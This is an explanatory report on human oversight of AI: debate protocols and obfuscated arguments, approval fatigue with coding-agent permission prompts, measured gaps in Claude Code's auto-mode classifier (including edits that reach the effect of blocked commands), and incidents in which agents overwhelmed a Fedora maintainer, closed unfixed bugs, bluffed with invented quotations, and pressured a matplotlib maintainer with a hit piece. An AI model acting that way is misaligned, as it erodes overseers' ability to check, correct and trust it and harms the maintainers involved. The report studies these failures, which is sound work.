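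A fixed number of questions can still be very large. When *K* is 1, the judge in the published protocol asks for about 20 million human judgements on the disputed step. The proof requires only that this number not grow with *T*, and a practical version would presumably use far fewer.

A more serious limitation is that the debaters must be able to write out an argument that people could check in full, and must predict human judgements accurately. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system's own computation may be short while the version that people can check is too long to produce. The debaters then have to explore the argument one branch at a time, which makes obfuscation possible again. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left that problem open in 2023.

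### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

The 2025 paper addresses this problem with *prover-estimator debate*. A prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives the probability that each one is true. The estimator never has to find the false subclaim.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes. The rules draw a yes or no at random with that probability, and the prover earns a small reward if it matches the prover's answer.
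2. The prover calls the estimator's latest probability too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The rules draw one combination at random from those probabilities and work out whether it makes the larger claim true. The result determines the round's reward.
5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and steps 2 to 5 repeat for that subclaim until the last round.
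6. In the last round, a person judges the evidence for the remaining claim, and the verdict replaces the random draw.

The prover's reward in each round is proportional to

*a*(*z* − *p*).

Here *p* is the estimator's earlier probability for the claim, and *z* is 1 if the claim turns out to be true and 0 if false. The prover sets *a* to 1 by calling *p* too low, to −1 by calling it too high, and to 0 by calling it about right. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Rewards grow each round, so an estimator that lies early loses more when the lie is exposed than it gained before.

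Suppose the 1,000-step argument has ten parts, each with ten sections of ten steps. The estimator can detect that exactly one step is false but can't locate it. Since the false step is equally likely to be in any part, the estimator can give each part a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks a part, and the estimator gives each of its sections a 99% chance of being true. In the chosen section, it gives each step a 99.9% chance.

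The prover might now claim that 99.9% is too low. The prover then gains 0.001 if the step is true and loses 0.999 if it is false. With one false step in 1,000, the average gain is zero. To gain on average, the prover would need to know more than the estimator does about where the flaw is.

In the older kind of debate, the opponent had to find a flaw in the argument. In this protocol, the prover has to find a flaw in the estimator's probabilities. If it can't, the estimator wins and the protocol rejects the argument.

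### Stable arguments and what the theorem guarantees

A correct argument can survive this default only if it is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about its subclaims do not add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of changing. This must hold at every level of the argument that the debate might reach.

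Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a claim that most studies of a drug show it to be effective. If two thirds of the studies support the drug, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. A claim that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true has a ρ of 10, because a 1% doubt about each can add up to a 10% doubt about the claim. If a claim needs more than half of its ten subclaims to be true, and all ten are, at least five would have to fail before the claim did, so ρ is 2.

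The main theorem has two parts. The first says that an honest prover who can answer every subclaim, and whose argument is ρ-stable, earns on average at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> in a debate with *d* levels. This holds however much computing power the estimator has. The second part says that for every prover there is an estimator that limits the prover's average reward to

*c*/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> + η,

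where *c* is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and η is a small margin of error. A prover who is often wrong therefore earns less than one who is always right, apart from this margin. The second part does not require stability, so an unstable argument doesn't make the protocol unsafe. It only makes the honest prover more likely to lose.

The estimator may need more computation than the prover, but only by a limited factor. If the prover presents *q* subclaims at a time, the bound includes the factor *q*2<sup>3*q*</sup>/η<sup>2</sup>. The part that depends on *q* is 128 for two subclaims but about 11 billion for ten, so a prover should present only a few at once.

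Stability also determines how many debates are needed in training to distinguish honest provers from dishonest ones. With *d* levels of *q* subclaims per claim, prover-estimator debate takes roughly ρ<sup>*d*</sup> debates, where ρ depends on stability, compared with *q*<sup>*d*</sup> when the opponent picks subclaims at random. For three levels of ten subclaims, random choice takes about 1,000 debates. Prover-estimator debate takes about 8 if each claim needs only a majority of its subclaims to be true and all of them are true. If every subclaim has to be true, ρ equals *q* and prover-estimator debate also takes about 1,000.

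So the protocol probably offers little help to an honest debater whose argument fails if any one of 1,000 steps is false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that the protocol will reject some correct arguments of this kind, and suggest giving mathematical proofs to proof-checking software instead. They are more hopeful about conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence, as in much of science.

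The original version of the theorem contained an error in its definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed it, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026. The theorem proves only that a suitable estimator exists. The procedure for constructing one uses the correct answers, which would take an enormous amount of computation to obtain, so in practice training would have to find the estimator some other way. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), another theoretical paper, studies protocols with a single prover and no opponent.

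### What trained debaters have done so far

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train a prover and an estimator on reading questions from QuALITY, using Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The larger models showed no clear improvement either, and the largest took four days to complete 120 training steps. Provers often wrote subclaims that had little to do with the original claim.

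Guan and Hou call this a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models can learn in training, although they list small models and shallow debates among the likely causes. Their smallest prover barely changed from its starting model during training, so the experiment gives little evidence about what a well-trained prover would do. They did not measure obfuscation or plant hidden flaws for the estimator to handle.

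Kenton and colleagues had more success with a simpler debate between a solver and a critic. Debate with word limits on the critic raised peak accuracy on new mathematics problems from 72.6% to 74.7%, and accuracy no longer collapsed as training continued. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%.

The solver had no word limit, so it could have buried mistakes in very long solutions. The researchers instead describe it taking shortcuts and sometimes declaring that a problem was flawed. But the judge could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own, so it often didn't need to follow the argument. A solver has more reason to obfuscate when the judge can't reach the answer any other way.

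When the researchers restricted the judge's reasoning, the critic began to bluff, inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy to nearly the level reached with the unrestricted judge. These bluffs differ from obfuscated arguments because anyone can expose an invented quotation by comparing it with the solution.

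In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic on the correct answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument can likewise recognize that a conclusion is false without being able to show it. In this test, however, the researchers suspect that the critic learned slowly because the judge gave inconsistent verdicts or tended to keep its initial verdict.

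Kenton and colleagues also cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) for the finding that debate without training helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. An obfuscated argument might defeat even such a critic, because recognising a wrong answer is easier than finding the false step in the argument for it.

Experiments with human judges have tested persuasion more than hidden flaws. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), one debater exploited a bias, such as people's preference for longer arguments. Judges who based their decision on inconsistencies in a story chose that debater in 2 of 8 cases, compared with 119 of 188 (63%) for all other judges. Eight cases are too few to show that looking for inconsistencies protects a judge. Only 13 of 194 written explanations directly mentioned a bias,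 and the judges who wrote them chose the debater exploiting a bias about as often as judges who noticed nothing.

Debate can still help human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when the researchers combined several judges' verdicts by weighted voting. Weaker AI judges showed no comparable gain in most settings, and debate sometimes made them less accurate. Automated training would probably rely on such AI judges.

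None of the reports on these experiments describes a trained AI debater building an obfuscated argument. The evidence for the problem comes from theory and from the human debates of 2020. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider obfuscation a likely result of training in some settings because it "emerged naturally" in earlier experiments, but the experiments they cite are those same human debates.

Guan and Hou recommend testing for obfuscation with deep arguments that contain hidden flaws, once training works reliably. Researchers could plant a false step, then measure how often the critic recognises that the conclusion is false and how often it can identify the false step. If training made solvers better at producing arguments that critics recognised as false but could not refute, that would be good evidence that the solvers had learned to obfuscate.

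## Permission prompts and the people who approve them

A person supervising a coding agent may get hundreds of short approval requests in a day, whereas the judge in a debate may face one argument that is too long to check. Coding agents are language models that can edit files and run commands on a computer. Before an agent takes an action that its settings do not already allow, it pauses and shows the user the command. The user can approve it once, refuse it, or tell the agent to stop asking about similar commands.

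Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes the coding agent's cautious original settings, which required users to approve every file edit and shell command. An unanswered prompt blocks the action, so the formal default is refusal. But the agent also stops working until the user responds, and the quickest way to restart it is to click "approve". Users who do this without reading the prompt make approval the default in practice.

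Even an attentive user may be unable to judge a prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, users had let the agent do everything without asking, because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code setup.py contains.

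### What a 93% approval rate shows

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of permission prompts. The company says accepting so many prompts leads to approval fatigue, in which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

A high approval rate does not show that people have stopped reading, because most requests may be harmless. Let *b* be the share of prompts that are dangerous, *h* the share of dangerous prompts that a user refuses, and *s* the share of safe prompts that the user refuses. The approval rate is

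1 − *bh* − (1 − *b*)*s*.

Suppose 5 prompts in every 1,000 are dangerous. Four very different users would have these approval rates:

| User | Dangerous prompts refused, out of 5 | Safe prompts refused, out of 995 | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, also refuses some pointless commands | 5 | 65 | 93% |
| Refuses 7% of prompts at random | 0.35 on average | 69.65 on average | 93% |
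| Reads everything, refuses only danger | 5 | 0 | 99.5% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The first two users have the same approval rate, but one catches every dangerous command and the other almost none. The increase from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous, because newer models may propose fewer bad commands.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. This suggests that people read some of what they are asked to approve. But a plan also gives them more to disagree with, and many who reject one probably just want the work done differently.

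*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that users' repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving rather than trust in the agent.

Reading 200 prompts carefully, at 20 seconds each, takes 67 minutes, and at the rate in the table, a user would find one dangerous command in that time. Skimming may be a reasonable choice for someone whose files are easy to restore.

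### Planting a dangerous command

The most direct way to test whether people still read prompts is to send them one they should refuse. Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew it was an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

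Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode, which uses a language model to check commands, blocked it in 937 of the same 1,053 cases (89%), including 800 where the tester had approved it. The testers refused only 6 commands that auto mode had allowed, so adding their check to auto mode would have raised the share stopped from 89% to 89.6%.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is direct evidence of declining attention, though fatigue seems to explain only a small part of the failure, since about five in six testers missed the command even early on. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who had answered 50 prompts may have clicked through them faster from the start.

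The testers' own files were not at risk, and people may be more careful with their own projects. But people who know they are in an evaluation often take more care than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make auto mode the default. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve commands. But he notes that it still missed 11%, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting attacks.

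### Users who switch the prompts off

Many users skip some or all of the prompts. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Five percent had a rule that allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the prompts that users still see.

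Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, summarises an earlier Anthropic study of how users change with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approvals about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. They also interrupted the agent more as they gained experience, from about 5% of turns to 9% (a turn is one user message and the agent's response to it). The newsletter describes this as a deliberate move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

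More interruptions may reflect closer supervision, but they don't prove it. A user who approves every step can stop the agent at a prompt and has less need to interrupt it. Interruptions also come after the agent has started, which may be too late if the command deletes something.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) covers almost 18,000 coding sessions that open-source developers agreed to share. In Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back after another 45.7%, for example by correcting the agent or reporting that its code had failed. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. The developers were clearly paying attention to the results, but they may still have approved every command without reading it.

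### Alert fatigue in medicine

Doctors face a similar stream of prompts. Prescribing software warns them when a drug might interact with another or the patient may be allergic to it, and they can change the order or override the alert. Overriding an alert is like approving an agent's command, because both let the action go ahead.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors in one Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts in 2020, which is close to Anthropic's 93%.

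Many of these overrides were correct. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* reports that only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant, although the researchers had chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. But all five studies in the review that looked at harm found more adverse drug effects after inappropriate overrides.

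*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for why clinicians ignore alerts. The first is overload, in which people get too much information and have too little time to pick out what matters. The second is habituation, which the paper calls desensitization, in which people respond less to an alert the more often they have seen it.

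A study followed 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, who received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder with each additional reminder per visit. For example, if a clinician accepted 20% of reminders at three per visit, at that rate they would accept 14% at four and about 10% at five.

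Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeated reminders. A repeat means the same reminder to the same clinician about the same patient within a year, and about a quarter of reminders were repeats. The number of patients or visits made no measurable difference. These comparisons are between clinicians, so differences in their patients may explain part of the effect.

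To test for habituation, Ancker and colleagues tracked acceptance of six new reminders. If habituation were occurring, acceptance would start high and then fall, but this happened with only one reminder, for flu vaccination in patients over 65. They think it fell because many of those patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere by later in the season.

Six reminders are too few to rule out habituation. The clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have grown used to reminders in general before the new ones appeared. In an earlier experiment cited by Ancker and colleagues, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

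### Different remedies for overload and habituation

If overload is the main problem, removing uninformative prompts should help. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it dropped irrelevant alerts. If people have become habituated, changing how alerts look or retiring old ones may help. A software team could also rotate reviewers or give them breaks.

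The testers' decline from 17% to 5% could have either cause. To separate them, researchers could give two groups 50 prompts that take equally long to read, nearly identical for one group and varied for the other. They could then plant a dangerous command. If the group with nearly identical prompts missed it more often, that would suggest habituation.

Reducing the number of prompts can also remove useful ones. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulates users who become more likely to approve with each prompt, and finds that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter. How quickly the simulated users tire is an assumption, so the simulation cannot show how many prompts a real person can handle.

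People who review agents' finished code also approve more of it as they gain experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

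Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation, but they had no direct measure of code quality, and the agents may have improved. Even at the end, reviewers approved fewer than half of the submissions, so approval was far from automatic. The median time from submission to review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which may mean that reviewers had a growing backlog and that overload could be part of the explanation. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also reports a rise in approvals, but not the expected decline in reviewers' language.

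### How supervising agents may weaken the supervisor

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the harm outlasts a single tiring session because using and supervising agents gradually weakens the skills that good supervision needs. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over.

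Supervisors of coding agents have to follow a long plan, judge the safety of each step and do their own work at the same time. Meanwhile, the agent produces records faster than anyone can read them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers coped by assuming that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

The evidence for a lasting loss of skill comes mostly from other kinds of AI use. It includes an observational study of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies and brain measurements of people who wrote essays with a language model. These studies make the argument plausible, but neither followed people who supervised agents.

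Mitchell and colleagues also warn that training on tired users' approvals, like training on hurried graders' verdicts, could reward output that discourages scrutiny, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. They have not demonstrated this, and none of these studies has shown an agent that learned to tire its user. The prompts come from permission systems that people designed, and users' fatigue is a by-product.

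Their remedies include:

- asking users to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation
- grouping related changes so that users can review them together
- planting known errors, and giving people who miss them a break, a different task or more training
- having people regularly do the underlying work without AI
- separating the person who approves the work from anyone who benefits from its approval.

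Some of these measures would add to the user's load. Writing down an opinion before every prompt would take far longer than clicking "approve", so this could work only for a few important decisions. Planted errors also take up attention, and it takes many of them to estimate one person's catch rate. If someone catches 10 out of 20, their true rate could plausibly be from 30% to 70%. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that employers could use such monitoring for surveillance.

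One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. One reply is that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorize as they happen. A study found that experienced Claude Code users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted more often, which gives the objection some support. However, it did not measure whether those users caught more mistakes.

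Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs help, but don't think they solve the problem, because reading them takes the same attention that users are short of. They also reject the idea that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary, because nobody has yet demonstrated agents that reliable. A practical difficulty is that users may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI, according to early evidence the paper cites.

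### Sandboxes, rules and a classifier

A sandbox confines an agent to an environment where its commands cannot reach anything important, so it doesn't need to ask before running each one. Anthropic describes this as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability, and tasks that need network access break the isolation. Users can also approve a whole plan at once. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists this as a way to reduce fatigue, along with permanent permissions, which spare the user the most prompts but quietly widen what the agent may do.

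Auto mode sorts actions by risk. Reading and searching files needs no approval, and neither does editing files inside the project, since users can review those edits later. A language model, used as a classifier, checks nearly everything else and decides whether to block it. Its first stage gives a quick yes-or-no answer and is biased towards blocking. If that answer is to block, a second stage reasons about the case before deciding.

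The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents, while the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate with both stages could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

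The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it the way the trained models in the 2024 reading experiment persuaded their graders. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent can try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops and asks the user. Without this limit, an agent could keep trying until something got through. If each dangerous attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, there would be a 43% chance that at least one of three would pass. The real figure may be lower, because similar attempts will probably get similar verdicts.

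*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of Claude Code's auto mode, found much higher error rates on 128 tasks that deliberately left the scope or risk of the work unclear. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% were edits inside the project, which the classifier never checked. Among the actions it did check, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

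Ji and colleagues stress that these tasks differ from ordinary use, so their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17% figure. But it exposes a gap in the rules, because an agent can sometimes edit a file to get the same effect as a command the classifier would have blocked. The test dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has changed auto mode since then.

Anthropic later commissioned its own outside tests from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which wrote artificial attacks and recommended improvements. The share of these attacks that auto mode missed then fell from 12% to 7%.

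| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases at Anthropic | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Deliberately ambiguous tasks (Ji and colleagues) | 81.0% |
| Commands planted among testers' prompts | 11% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after improvements | 7% |

Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each against three Claude models with auto mode on, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If each scenario counts as one trial, the result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. Auto mode may also have contributed little, since only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. Later in August, a security researcher reported successful attacks in small samples, according to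 *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), later versions start in auto mode on every plan. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

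### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, override or disregard that output, and intervene. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions even when they are wrong. An agent doing ordinary software work would probably not count as high-risk, but one that screens job applicants could.

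The duty does not apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether people can realistically do it at every decision. A company could train its staff about automation bias, give them working stop buttons, and still send them more requests than they have time to read.

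## The agent that wore down a Fedora installer maintainer

A reviewer can run out of time on a single request if every objection brings another reply. Something like this seems to have happened in May 2026 at Fedora, a Linux operating system, after an AI agent proposed an incorrect change to its installer, Anaconda. Adam Williamson of Fedora's quality assurance team told the Fedora mailing list that the agent had answered objections with generated justifications that "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix".

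### Seven weeks of activity

The agent acted through the account of a person who had used Fedora's bug tracker since at least 2016. Williamson reviewed the account's history for the year and found legitimate activity in January and nothing suspicious until 7 April, when someone changed a bug's severity and priority for no obvious reason. On 12 May the account took over a bug for the first time, and it took over dozens more in the next two weeks. Fedora expects the person assigned to a bug to be able to fix the package, but as far as Williamson could tell, the account's owner maintained none of these packages.

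The agent also closed bugs that nobody had fixed. Fedora distributes software that separate "upstream" projects write, so a fix helps Fedora's users only once Fedora has shipped it. The agent closed some reports as soon as it had proposed a fix upstream. It dismissed others as not bugs, in several cases with a comment that mostly repeated the report. In one comment, it blamed a computer's firmware with great confidence and told the reporter to install a driver, which Williamson considered difficult and potentially problematic.

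Developers looking for open bugs don't see closed reports, so closing an honest report hides it much as a long queue would. Williamson went through every affected bug himself to repair the damage.

The related code came from two accounts on GitHub, where Anaconda's developers review changes, and one on the site of KDE, a desktop software project. LWN, a Linux news site, reports in *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* that several upstream projects received pull requests and accepted some.

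### A fix for the wrong problem

The incorrect fix, Anaconda pull request 7074, responded to a failed installation. The tool Anaconda used to register Fedora in the computer's firmware had reported that it could not allocate memory. The agent proposed adding "split_lock_detect" to the list of startup options that Anaconda copies from the installation session to the installed system. This option controls how Linux reacts to split locks, a kind of memory access that can slow down the whole computer.

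The agent claimed that its change would avoid a crash. Eric Sandeen, who replied to Williamson on the Fedora mailing list, briefly read the relevant Linux code and could not tell where that claim came from. It may have come from a routine startup message, which appears even on healthy computers if their processors detect split locks. The message describes Linux's policy, which is to crash if its own core code causes a split lock and only warn if another program does.

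harryfrecker (2026), who reported the failure, had already tried turning off split lock detection during installation. The computer did not crash, but the installation still failed while setting up the boot entries. That result was public on 21 May. Copying the setting to the installed system would also have been too late to help, because the installation failed before anyone could start that system.

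Borisov's *Fedora Account Compromise Raises AI Agent Supply Chain Concerns* identifies Martin Kolman as an Anaconda maintainer. Kolman announced on 28 May that the team had reverted the change. He then found that two of the agent's pull requests had already been released in Anaconda 45.5 on 26 May. He did not name them, but the incorrect fix was probably one of the two, because he was answering a question about it. He suggested withdrawing that build and making a new one the next day.

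The change probably reached few ordinary users. The failed installation was of Fedora 44, using Anaconda 44.30, so version 45.5 was presumably for Fedora 45, which was still in development. The change would also have had no effect for anyone who had not set the option.

### Why merging ended the exchange

An unanswered pull request stays unmerged, so the formal default favored the maintainer. The agent needed the maintainer to act, and it asked for a decision again with each reply.

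If each reply has 400 words, or about 530 tokens, writing one costs about half a cent at $10 per million tokens. Rereading the discussion first may raise that to a few cents. The maintainer can read the reply in under two minutes, but checking its claims about Linux might take 15. Each new justification may also contain new claims that the maintainer has to check.

A reviewer on the Linux kernel mailing list described the same problem in June 2026, after receiving 15 related patches whose reasoning seemed to come from a language model. Analysing all the technical issues would have taken hours more, perhaps a week, and then replies, replies to the replies, and new versions of the patches would have followed. The reviewer called this an "asymmetry of maintainer resource", but admitted that nobody can be certain a model did the reasoning.

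A maintainer can stop the agent's replies by merging its change. If the maintainer expects six more replies, each taking 15 minutes to deal with, merging saves an hour and a half. That may seem worthwhile when the change, like this agent's, adds one harmless-looking option to a list and would take ten minutes to revert. Persistence probably works best on small changes, because maintainers will argue for much longer about one that could erase a disk.

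Closing the pull request would have been as quick as merging it. In a Hacker News thread with the same title as LWN's article, one reader wrote that in their projects, overwhelming a maintainer leads to a ban, not a merge. Another asked why maintainers argue with pushy contributors at all. Maintainers may give in partly because a refusal invites an appeal, whereas merging the code ends the dispute. The Anaconda team also thought at first that it was dealing with an eager newcomer, whom most projects would want to keep.

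Persistence can succeed even if each reply has little chance of working. If a maintainer gives in to any one reply with probability *q*, the chance of giving in at some point during *n* replies is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Chance of giving in to each reply | After 3 replies | After 10 replies | After 30 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.9% | 18.3% | 45.5% |
| 5% | 14.3% | 40.1% | 78.5% |
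| 10% | 27.1% | 65.1% | 95.8% |

The formula assumes that the maintainer is equally likely to give in at every reply. A real maintainer may become more likely to give in as the discussion goes on, or may get suspicious and stop answering. The formula still shows why a contributor who never gets tired has an advantage over one who gives up after three attempts.

Some people who submit generated work do give up. Jonathan Corbet, who edits LWN and maintains the Linux kernel's documentation, describes a newcomer who sent a large batch of machine-generated documentation patches. Reviewers asked sharp questions and got no answer. Corbet took the silence to mean that the sender did not care much about the work. The reviewers had wasted time reading the patches, but they did not have to review them again.

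### Exhaustion, persuasion or habit

Neither Williamson's message nor the press accounts give the number of replies to the maintainer or the arguments in them. "Overwhelmed" could describe three long answers or thirty short ones, and it is the judgement of someone who read the discussion afterwards.

An Anaconda developer gave a milder account on the Fedora mailing list. The team had spent "quite a lot of time" reviewing the pull requests, and the replies had seemed a bit weird but still plausible. The agent had not argued with the team or ignored its questions, so it sounds more like a patient contributor who was wrong than an attacker.

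Plausible answers may therefore have persuaded the maintainer as well as tired them. More time could have helped, since Sandeen, who said he was no expert on the subject, needed only a quick look at the code to doubt the fix. But a maintainer who finds the answers convincing has little reason to look. Exhaustion and persuasion probably both played a part, and without a record of how the maintainer reached the decision, it is hard to say which mattered more.

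We also don't know whether the agent persisted in order to wear the maintainer down. Developers often set up coding agents to respond to review comments until a task is finished, and such an agent would keep replying even if nothing in its instructions or training had to do with tiring people. Training could also have rewarded persistence, because agents that keep working on a problem complete more tasks.

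The agent's instructions and logs would help settle whether its persistence was a strategy or a habit, but whoever ran it has not published them. Researchers could also test this directly by having several agents defend the same faulty patch against the same scripted objections from a maintainer who sometimes mentions being short of time. More or longer replies after those mentions would suggest a strategy, but habit would be the simpler explanation if the agents replied at the same rate either way.

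### Who ran the agent

Williamson wrote to the account's owner on 27 May, assuming the owner was running the agent. The owner replied within hours that someone had stolen his credentials and that he had nothing to do with the agent. He said he had recovered his accounts and would mark anything he had personally verified with an invented code word.

Williamson had doubts. The GitHub account that the owner now called his official one was an hour old, and his latest emails did not read like his earlier ones and had different technical headers. The code word proved nothing, since anyone who had read the message could type it. Williamson listed three possibilities:

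- the owner was telling the truth and was back in control
- nobody had stolen the account, and the owner had been running the agent all along
- an attacker still controlled the owner's email and had written the replies.

Williamson said he could not tell which was true. It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* presents the theft as fact, but Fedora's discussion did not establish it. LWN calls the motive a mystery.

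The Anaconda developer pointed out that an attacker preparing to insert harmful code might behave similarly, making harmless changes until the project trusted them. Williamson had found nothing "outright *malicious*" by then. The pointless fix could equally be a clumsy attempt to build trust or the work of an unsupervised agent trying to be helpful.

### Pressure and deception in other projects

The developer was thinking of XZ Utils, compression tools that most Linux systems include. In 2022 several accounts on its mailing list complained about slow progress and urged the project's maintainer, Lasse Collin, to share control. Collin explained that it was an unpaid hobby and that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do. A helpful contributor known as Jia Tan became a maintainer and in early 2024 released versions containing a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers.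 Red Hat recounts that the engineer Andres Freund noticed slow remote logins with the new version, warned the Debian project on 27 March and published his findings two days later.

Collin was already short of time and energy when the complaints began, and whoever wrote them took advantage of that. The accounts were probably fake, so the affair combined deception with pressure on an exhausted person. The Fedora maintainer merged a single change, which can be reverted in minutes, whereas Collin gave Jia Tan the right to make releases.

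After Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer, refused an agent's code in February 2026, the agent pressured him with a blog post. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reproduces the post, which attributes the refusal to insecurity and accuses him of protecting "his little fiefdom". Slashdot's *Autonomous AI Agent Apparently Tries to Blackmail Maintainer Who Rejected Its Code* quotes his estimate that about a quarter of the people he saw commenting sided with the agent. The post did not get the code accepted, but such support could make the next refusal harder for him or another maintainer.

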